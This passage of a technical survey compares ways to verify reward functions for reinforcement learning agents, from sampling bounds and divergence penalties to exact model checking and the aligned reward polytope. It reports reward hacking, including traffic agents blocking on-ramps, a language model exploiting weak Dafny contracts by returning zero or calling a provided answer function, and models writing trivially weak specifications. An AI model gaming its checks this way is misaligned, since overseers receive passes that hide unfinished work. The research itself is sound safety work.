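The choice has to cover the whole episode, because picking from the top tenth of actions at each of 100 steps would allow C to reach 10¹⁰⁰. MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the base distribution. In Carey's experiments on three simulated tasks, quantilizers achieved a higher true score than agents that maximised a flawed reward. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on a hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two.

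### Low average error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study the same problem for rewards learned from data. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error level some realistic data distributions allow high regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the trained policy's return, both under the true reward, scaled here to run from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

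The first author, Lukas Fluri, sets out the assumptions in an online summary. The environment is a Markov decision process with a known data distribution D over states and actions. On average under D, the learned reward differs from the true one by at most a fraction ε of the true reward's range. The agent then finds an optimal policy for the learned reward. D counts as safe if every learned reward within this error leads to regret below a limit L. A single exception makes D unsafe, however unlikely a learning algorithm is to produce it.

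The reassuring theorem applies if D gives every state-action pair some probability. There is then an error level small enough to make D safe, because the learned reward has to be nearly right everywhere. The summary gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest probability in D) × L

The range of returns is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of rewards, so this condition limits ε to at most the smallest state-action probability times L/√2. If the rarest state-action pair has a probability of one in a million and the designer accepts a regret of 0.1, the average error must stay below 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the reward's range. A better proof could relax the condition by at most a factor of √2.

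The pessimistic result starts from a fixed ε. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least L, and the state-action pairs it visits have a total probability below ε under D. A learned reward can then be far too high on those pairs and correct everywhere else, which makes the bad policy optimal while keeping the average error below ε. The corner example doesn't quite meet this condition, because the robot crosses ordinary cells on its way, but it fails for the same reason.

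In some environments every data distribution D is unsafe. This happens if there are at least 1/ε policies with high regret and no two of them share a state-action pair, because D must then give at least one of them a probability of ε or less. Each of these policies must take a different action in the start state, so there cannot be more of them than there are actions. For a robot with eight moves, the result applies only if the average error ε is at least 1/8. A chatbot has far more possible responses, so the result can apply to much smaller errors. Fluri's example is a harmful answer that can be written in many unusual styles.

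Many designers add regularisation, a penalty for straying from a trusted reference policy. With this penalty, the reassuring theorem guarantees only that the trained policy will have less regret than the reference policy, and only if the reference policy is not already the best choice under the true reward and the penalty combined. The pessimistic result still holds in a weaker form. For any fixed penalty, D is unsafe if it gives the worst policy a small enough probability, but that probability has to be smaller than it would without the penalty.

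The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of Q/P under the new policy, so it grows slowly as Q/P rises. Suppose a robot behaves like the sampled rollouts, except that it always ends up in the corner. Its divergence over whole rollouts is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. If the penalty is one point of reward per unit of divergence, two steps in the corner, worth 9 points each, outweigh it.

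These results concern arbitrary learned functions. A synthesised reward has far less freedom, since a weighted sum of three features cannot take a separate value in each rare state. It can still be wrong in states where one of its features is wrong, as the delivery count is in the corner. Fluri also cautions that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that it is an open question how far these failures explain errors in practice.

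### When one reward can stand in for another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimise a substitute, or proxy, for the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, not counting ties.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, since it never reverses a true ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much. A proxy that gives 1 point for each room can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the rooms' true values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, it never reverses a ranking. If the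 kitchen is instead worth 3, it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, which is truly worth more.

Over all policies, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value. The proof is short if a policy may toss a coin at the start and stick to the outcome:

1. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. They then share a best policy and a worst policy.
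2. Mixing these two in different proportions produces every value in between. Any other policy therefore has the same value as some mixture under the first reward, and the same value as some mixture under the second.
3. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the rewards are hackable after all.
4. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies alike.

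Skalse and colleagues prove the same for policies that choose actions from the current state alone. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. But for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

Synthesis requires only that every acceptable policy beat every unacceptable one. It leaves the order within each group open, so a synthesised reward can meet all its constraints and still be hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. The theorem does show that a designer who replaces a detailed true reward with a simpler one should expect some pairs of policies to be ranked wrongly, though whether those pairs matter depends on which policies training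 produces.

### Training that tolerates wrong rewards

A recent experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question had a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. Another language model, the verifier, decided which criteria a response met, and these decisions supplied the reward. The researchers screened 52 verifiers and selected 12 for the training. Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored the results and served as the reference for measuring each verifier's agreement on a set of fixed responses.

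Training with a verifier that agreed more closely with the references did not reliably produce a better model. On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 when trained with the expensive verifier Grok 4.20 and 0.45 with the cheap Gemma 4 26B. It scored 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, although that verifier agreed with the references more closely than Grok did. Across all the subjects, training with Gemma 4 26B came within 0.010 of the best verifier on average and achieved 95 per cent of the available improvement, at 98.8 per cent less cost than grading with the reference models. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, so it may do less well on new tasks.

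Training with some verifiers made models worse. The smallest model fell well below its untrained score when it learned from LFM2 24B, whose agreement on the harder medical questions was only 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other verifiers both had an agreement of about 0.76 on these questions, but their results differed. Training with Gemma 4 26B produced one of the best models, while training Qwen3 8B with itself as the verifier produced a model that scored below the untrained one. The average error was about the same in both cases, so something else about the errors or the training made the difference.

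Random errors do little damage because they cancel out. If a pass-or-fail grade flips by chance with probability η, a response that deserves to pass with probability R earns on average

η + (1 − 2η) × R

At η = 0.2, the average reward is 0.2 + 0.6R. A better response still earns more on average, but the difference shrinks to 60 per cent of its true size and learning may take longer. This fits an earlier experiment that Plesner and colleagues cite, in which random errors in up to 20 per cent of coding test results reduced performance by about one point.

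A synthesised reward is a fixed formula, so it gives the robot the same excess reward each time it visits the corner, and more training makes the robot more likely to go there. The evidence on random noise therefore does not apply. The experiments with real verifiers are more relevant because a language model's mistakes are partly systematic. They show that models can improve despite such mistakes, at least in short runs.

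None of this contradicts Fluri's theorems, under which a low average error can, but need not, accompany high regret. The experiments also cover a milder case, with training that lasted about 100 steps, and the researchers did not test specifically for reward hacking. They measured agreement on fixed responses, not on those the trained models produced. If a trained model had learned to produce responses that merely appealed to both its verifier and the reference models, its score would have gone up. Longer or stronger training can produce a different result even if the reward is unchanged, as it did for the coding model that learned to game its tests.

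### Staying close to known behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives direct evidence of how much harm optimising a proxy reward can do. In each of its five tasks, the proxy correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a sensible base policy visits. In a traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. Agents trained on the proxy blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so cars already on the motorway moved freely while the others waited indefinitely.

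The researchers then added a penalty for departing from the base policy. One version compared the probabilities of actions in each state, and another compared how often the two policies visit each state and action. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
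| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as on actions |

Training on the proxy alone made all five agents worse than the base policy. The penalty on actions didn't help in two tasks because small changes compound over an episode. If an insulin controller gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. The figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not identify without knowing the true reward.

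Both penalties in the table use the χ² divergence, which is the average of Q/P − 1 under the new policy and grows much faster than the KL divergence. For the robot that always ends up in the corner, χ² over whole rollouts is 999,999, and its square root is about 1,000. A penalty of one point per unit of the square root would therefore subtract about 1,000 points, more than the 820 the corner can give.

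Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst of all the true rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy. Measuring gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward, they prove that

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

Laidlaw and colleagues had proved a similar bound:

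true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 2, the newer formula guarantees a true gain of 0.20 and the older one 0.19. Both guarantees fall to zero at the same point, here χ² = 2.78, so the newer formula gives a higher guarantee but covers no additional policies. Neither formula applies to a policy that visits states the base policy never visits.

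Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method on their benchmark tasks. One version of their method assumes that the true reward, like a synthesised reward, is a weighted sum of known features, and identifies the weights under which the policy would do worst. A designer could use these weights to see which features the policy exploits. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training. The researchers excluded trajectories that visited places the base policy had not visited from the worst-case figures, and reported separately how common such visits were.

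This work assumes that a true numerical reward exists and that the designer can guess its correlation with the proxy. A task statement gives neither the reward nor the correlation, so the simple bound C × ε is easier to apply to a synthesised reward. Like the theorems on regret, both approaches imply that sampling evidence supports a policy only while the policy stays close to the behaviour the designer sampled.

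### Sampling from partly trained agents

Instead of holding the agent back, the designer can let the sampling distribution follow it:

1. Train the agent for a short time on the candidate reward and save a copy.
2. Run the copy many times and check the task constraints on these rollouts.
3. If a constraint fails, add it to the linear program, compute a new reward and start again.
4. Otherwise, continue training and repeat the check.

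Suppose each stage of training makes visits to the corner ten times as likely. After four stages the rate rises from one in a million to 1 per cent, and 300 rollouts have a 95 per cent chance of including a visit. One stage later, a visit is practically certain. Six rounds of 300 make 1,800 rollouts, whereas the original planner would need about three million for a 95 per cent chance of a visit. With the new constraint, the program could raise the step penalty from 1 to 10, and the penalty for water in proportion. Going to the corner would then earn −80, less than the −70 for the intended delivery.

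Rounds without violations also give a limited guarantee. If 3,000 rollouts show no violation, the current copy's failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the next stage makes no rollout more than ten times as likely, its failure rate is at most 1 per cent. As before, the error probability has to be split across the rounds.

The guarantee depends on gradual change, but training sometimes changes behaviour abruptly. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. In another case, with better optimisation, a simulated runner learned to cartwheel, which earned so much more reward than its earlier behaviour that it broke the simulator. A clean check just before such a jump would not predict it. C is also hardest to estimate where it matters most. Liu and colleagues found that the network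 that estimates how far a policy has moved can miss rare situations unless it is trained enough, and perhaps even then.

Some agents never find the fault. If exploration reaches the corner once in a million episodes, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing it. All copies of that agent will then pass, even though a more capable planner would go straight to the corner. An adversarial search might find the corner first, but a failed search would again put no limit on the risk.

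Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on the learned reward in a controlled setting and validating that policy before deployment. A few test runs of the trained robot would show whether it drives to the corner, but the designer would have to repeat them if the robot kept learning.

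## What can exact verification certify that simulation cannot?

A designer who samples constraints and finds no violation can lower the upper limit on the violation rate but cannot bring it to zero, and an agent that maximises the reward can make even a very rare violation common. Exact verification covers every case of a stated model, by proof or exhaustive computation, so if it succeeds, the model contains no violation for the agent to exploit.

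### A proof for the delivery robot

The delivery robot's reward can be verified by hand. The designer sets the penalty for a wet cell to p = 99 and argues as follows:

1. On a grid of 100 cells, the shortest dry route, where one exists, takes at most 99 steps and earns at least 10 − 99 = −89.
2. A route through water takes at least one step and enters at least one wet cell, so it earns at most 10 − 1 − 99 = −90.
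3. The dry route therefore earns at least 1 point more.

Exact verification covers all 1.3 × 10³⁰ layouts without examining any of them individually. By the rule of three, random sampling would need about 4 × 10³⁰ draws to lower the upper limit on the violation rate to one in 1.3 × 10³⁰. If episodes end after 100 steps, a robot that never delivers gets a total reward of at most −100, so it does not benefit from refusing to move either.

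### Solving for every optimal policy

Most tasks allow no such shortcut, but with a complete model a computer can carry out the earlier check on optimal policies without relying on estimates. It first computes the highest expected return the agent can achieve from each state. It then scores each action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted average of these returns over the possible next states, and keeps only the highest-scoring actions in each state, including ties. The reward passes if no policy that uses only these actions breaks the task's requirement with more than the permitted probability. In the layout with the nine-row strip and p = 6, only routes through the water remain, so the probability of breaking the requirement is 1 and the reward fails. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) also uses "verify" to mean checking that a requirement holds under all possible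 strategies.

A pass in exact verification covers every agent that maximises the reward, whatever algorithm trained it. It doesn't cover every task constraint, because an acceptable policy that is far from optimal might earn less than an unacceptable one. In the strict version of a task, where all acceptable policies must tie for the best value, the designer must also check that every acceptable policy is optimal. Together, the two checks cover all the constraints.

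Rounding can make tied actions look unequal. If one route earns 0.1 + 0.2 and another earns 0.3, ordinary computer arithmetic puts the first ahead by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the program discards the second. If the second route leads through water, the check misses the fault. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) points out that policy iteration, which improves a policy repeatedly until no change helps, gives exact results if it uses exact arithmetic throughout. According to *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), this is too slow for all but relatively small models. A faster precaution is to keep every action whose value is within 2e of the best, where e is a proven limit on the error of each value. The check may then raise a false alarm, but it cannot overlook an optimal action.

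The usual method, value iteration, starts from a rough guess and repeats the calculation until the values barely change, but this doesn't prove a limit on the error. Suppose a robot keeps trying to open a door, and each attempt succeeds with a probability of one in a million. It will eventually succeed with probability 1. But the first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.000001, so a program that stops at changes of that size reports almost 0. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that this problem also affects practical benchmarks. Its method also computes the probability that the agent could still reach the target later, which gives a limit on the error. With a discount factor γ, the limit is simply γ/(1 − γ) times the last change.

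The model checker itself may also be wrong because of programming mistakes, unsound methods, rounding, or faults in outside software such as linear-program solvers. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) describe these sources of error and extend the model checker Storm to produce, with each result, a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

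For the robot, a certificate could give each state a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for every wet cell. If, for every remaining action, the next state's number is on average no higher than the current state's, then each number is an upper limit on the probability of ever entering water from that state. A start state numbered 0 is therefore safe. Chatterjee and colleagues proved their certificates sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and produced a formally verified checker.

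### The aligned reward polytope

Solving the decision process again for every candidate reward is slow if there are many candidates. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that a designer prepares once and can then apply to any reward built on the same features. The test is meant to confirm that a robot maximising its own reward function will always act optimally under a person's known reward function.

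The same test works for a synthesised reward. The person's reward only defines which actions are right in each state, so the designer can replace it with a list of acceptable actions and a reference policy π that takes only those actions.

Suppose first that each state has one acceptable action. Let Φ(s, a) be the feature expectations when the agent starts in state s, takes action a and follows π after that. A reward with weights w passes if

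w · (Φ(s, π(s)) − Φ(s, b)) > 0 for every state s and every other action b

Each inequality rules out half of all possible weight vectors. Brown and colleagues call the region that remains the aligned reward polytope, a polytope being a shape with flat sides. Passing is sufficient for the following reasons:

1. The inequalities mean that departing from π once, in any state, lowers the expected return.
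2. By the policy-improvement theorem, a policy that no such change can improve is optimal, so π is optimal under w.
3. The two sides of each comparison are therefore the best returns the agent can achieve after each action. Every other action b is strictly worse than π(s), so no optimal policy takes it.

The inequalities have to be strict because on the boundary of the polytope a wrong action can be as good as the right one. Synthesis needs a margin for the same reason.

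Sowerby and colleagues' linear program makes the same comparisons, so a reward it returns with a positive margin automatically passes the test if the program included every state. The test is useful when synthesis used only a sample of the constraints, or when the reward came from somewhere else.

Brown and colleagues also apply the test to states with several equally good actions, by comparing each of them with every worse one, but their proof has a gap in this case. Suppose that, for the person, turning left is worth 2 points and turning right leads to two doors worth 1 point each. The robot's reward gives 2 points for turning left, 1 for the first door and 5 for the second. If the reference policy uses the first door, the test compares 2 points with 1 and the robot passes, even though it will turn right and take the second door. The designer can close the gap by also requiring that, under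 the robot's reward, no equally good action earns more than the one the reference policy takes. The reward then fails because the second door earns more than the first.

Some good rewards fail the test too. With p = 6 and the six-row strip, the reward correctly ranks the dry route higher from the start cell. But the test also covers the cell directly in front of the strip. From there, the dry route takes 12 steps, while the route through the water takes 5 and enters one wet cell. The dry route's 7 extra steps lose 7 points but avoid a penalty of 6, so the product is −1 and the reward fails. A robot that follows the shortest dry route from the start cell never visits the cell in front of the strip, although a robot whose wheels slip might.

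Many of the inequalities are implied by the others, and linear programming can remove them. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot on an island has to reach a goal and stay out of the water. Two comparisons between trajectories were enough to verify any robot that maximises a reward built from the same features.

The researchers also tried several tests on agents with randomly drawn rewards in random grid worlds. Tests that used the weights, or the agent's preferences between trajectories, made no mistakes. Tests that used only the agent's actions in certain states sometimes passed misaligned agents, because an agent with a bad reward can still choose the right action in a given state. Taking the states from the polytope's inequalities required few questions but gave more false positives than taking them from whole demonstrations, which required more questions. A third test used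 states where the best action was much better than the average one. It needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward did not become more complex.

No finite number of action queries can verify a policy that may choose at random. If a policy picks a wrong action 1 per cent of the time in some state, 100 independent queries in that state will all return a correct action with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

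In a driving simulator with continuous states, the researchers could not list every inequality, so they approximated the polytope with preferences between sampled trajectories. With preferences from a simulated person, one test correctly classified every reward in a test set using only six of the original 100 questions. This result comes from a sample of rewards and isn't a proof.

In a pilot study, the researchers supplied the human preferences themselves, and accuracy peaked at 72 per cent. They also supplied the correct answers, by judging whether one optimal trajectory for each reward seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores states that a reasonable policy rarely reaches.

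### Checking the formula by itself

A designer can also check the reward formula without a full model of the environment. Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues did this for a simulated racing car in *MOVEMO*. They wrote the reward as six small state machines with 21 states in total, for goals such as staying in the middle of the road, keeping to a target speed and avoiding damage. They limited each input, such as speed, to a range of evenly spaced values. The model checker Uppaal then searched every possible state for one that broke a stated property. If it found one, they could correct the reward and repeat the check. Other software turned the finished state machines into a program that issued the rewards during training.

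One property required the speed reward to be negative on a straight road if the car is more than 10 km/h off its target speed. The published formula covers only cars that are too slow. Another required the total reward to be positive if the car is undamaged, in the middle of the road and within 10 km/h of its target speed. As printed, this formula applies only when the "speed error" is below 10 and the car is more than 10 km/h below its target. If both terms refer to the same difference, no state meets both conditions, and the formula is true whatever the reward. A designer can catch this kind of mistake by first using the model checker to search for a state that meets the conditions.

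These properties concern the reward at a single moment, whereas a task constraint compares the total rewards of policies. With p = 6, a step onto a wet cell always earns 6 points less than the same step onto a dry one, so the delivery robot's reward would pass a check that water is penalised. But crossing the puddle still earns a higher total whenever the detour is longer than 6 steps.

In the racing experiments, the car learned faster with the verified reward than with a standard one, and it spent more time in the middle of the road. But with other cars on the track, it was stuck 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 29.7 per cent under the standard reward.

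### The cost of covering every state

Solving a decision process takes time polynomial in the number of states |S| and actions |A|. According to the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, one round of value iteration takes up to |A| × |S|² operations, and one round of policy iteration up to |A| × |S|² + |S|³. With four actions and a million states, that is up to 4 × 10¹² operations per round for value iteration and about 10¹⁸ for policy iteration. Value iteration is much faster if each action can lead to only a few states.

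The number of rounds value iteration needs depends on the discount factor γ. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995) gives a worst-case bound proportional to 1/(1 − γ) × log(1/(1 − γ)). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes this bound 15 times as large.

The main obstacle to exact verification is the number of states. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, explains that each state is a combination of values for all the variables, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as state explosion. Adding one variable with ten possible values makes a round of policy iteration take about 1,000 times as long. Twelve such variables give a trillion states, and storing one number for each takes 8 terabytes. The polytope test has the same problem because it needs feature expectations for every state and action. *Formally Verifying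 and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) used a model of hospital treatment small enough to check completely, but warns that a complete check will not always be feasible.

Checking a single trained agent can take much less work. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) builds the model outwards from the start state, adding only the actions the policy might take and the states they lead to. Storm then computes the probability of failure from this smaller model.

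One of their test environments was Avoidance, a grid game with two moving obstacles. A policy that always took its most likely action could reach only 625 of the 15,625 states, and the whole check took 1.5 seconds. In Crazy Climber, a climbing game, the same kind of policy could reach 8,192 of 40,960 states.

The trained policies, however, chose at random among several actions, and in both games they could reach every state. Fixing the policy removed only some of the transitions between states. Each check took about 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the model. Checking the environments without a policy took two seconds at most, but showed only that at least one possible policy is certain to collide.

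Considering only the most likely actions saves time but can give the wrong answer. In Crazy Climber, this approach gave a collision probability of 0, while the policy's true probability was 1.

Gross and Spieker's method requires discrete states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state. The result applies to only one agent. To tell whether a failure comes from the reward or from training, the designer can compare returns as before, but with exact values, so the comparison has no sampling error.

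### Correct proofs about the wrong task

An exact result holds only for the model, features and task statement the designer supplied. The proof for p = 99 assumes a grid of 100 cells and a robot that moves exactly as commanded. In a building with 400 cells, a detour could be longer than 99 steps, and the reward could again favour the water.

If transition probabilities are uncertain, the designer can give each a range. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how Storm handles such models. The guarantee then covers every value in each range, though the true value may lie outside it.

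Features can also be wrong. The proof assumes that the reward counts one delivery per episode, but with the faulty sensor in the corner, the robot can collect 820 points for false deliveries without getting wet, however large the penalty for water.

An incomplete task statement is harder to notice, because the verifier reports success. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task had an English description and a formal contract. The model earned the full reward if the verifier proved that its program met the contract, and a tenth of that if the program compiled but failed verification. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

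Tan then inspected the logged answers to five of these tasks. The contract for one, "Cowbell Packing", required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that returned zero passed. In another, the contract included a function that computed the answer, so the model could earn the full reward by calling it. Neither shortcut required altering the contract, which would have earned no reward. The proofs were valid, but the contracts did not require the programs to perform the intended task.

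Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from weak contracts. Tan then had another language model rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark that the training tasks came from. Only 1,149 passed a filter for contracts that matched the description, did not give away too much of the solution and were not too easy.

Models that write the specifications themselves exploit the same weakness. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for specifications that any program satisfies, such as "ensures true", because these could otherwise score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails verification. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model earned its reward by writing specifications so weak that they passed the verifier trivially. The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as precise as a reference specification.

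A reward designer can test a task statement by confirming that it rejects some obviously bad policies, such as never moving. If the robot's task statement left out the delivery, a reward that penalised only water would pass the exact check.

### Five checks compared

The table sets two exact methods beside three that rely on simulation or search.

| Method | What a pass means | What a fail means | Main assumptions | Cost |
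|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bound | The violation rate is below a limit, with a stated chance of error | Violations may be too common; each confirmed one is a counterexample | Independent draws from a distribution that matches use | About 3/v draws without a violation for a limit of v at 95% confidence, however many states there are |
| Statistical model checking | This agent's failure rate is below a limit, with a stated chance of error | This agent probably fails too often, because of its reward or its training | A fixed agent and an accurate simulator | Hundreds or thousands of runs for failure rates near 1% |
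| Falsification | The search found nothing, which sets no limit on the violation rate | The reward has a fault, if the counterexample holds up on fresh seeds | A score that leads the search towards faults | Unpredictable; sometimes far less than random sampling |
| Polytope test | Every optimal policy is acceptable in the model | A wrong action is at least as good in some state, which the agent may never reach | Exact feature expectations, a weighted-sum reward and the extra rule for ties | One inequality for each state and wrong action, prepared once for all candidate rewards |
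| Model checking | The stated property holds throughout the model | The model contains a counterexample | An accurate model and a property that captures the task | Polynomial in the number of states, which is exponential in the number of variables |
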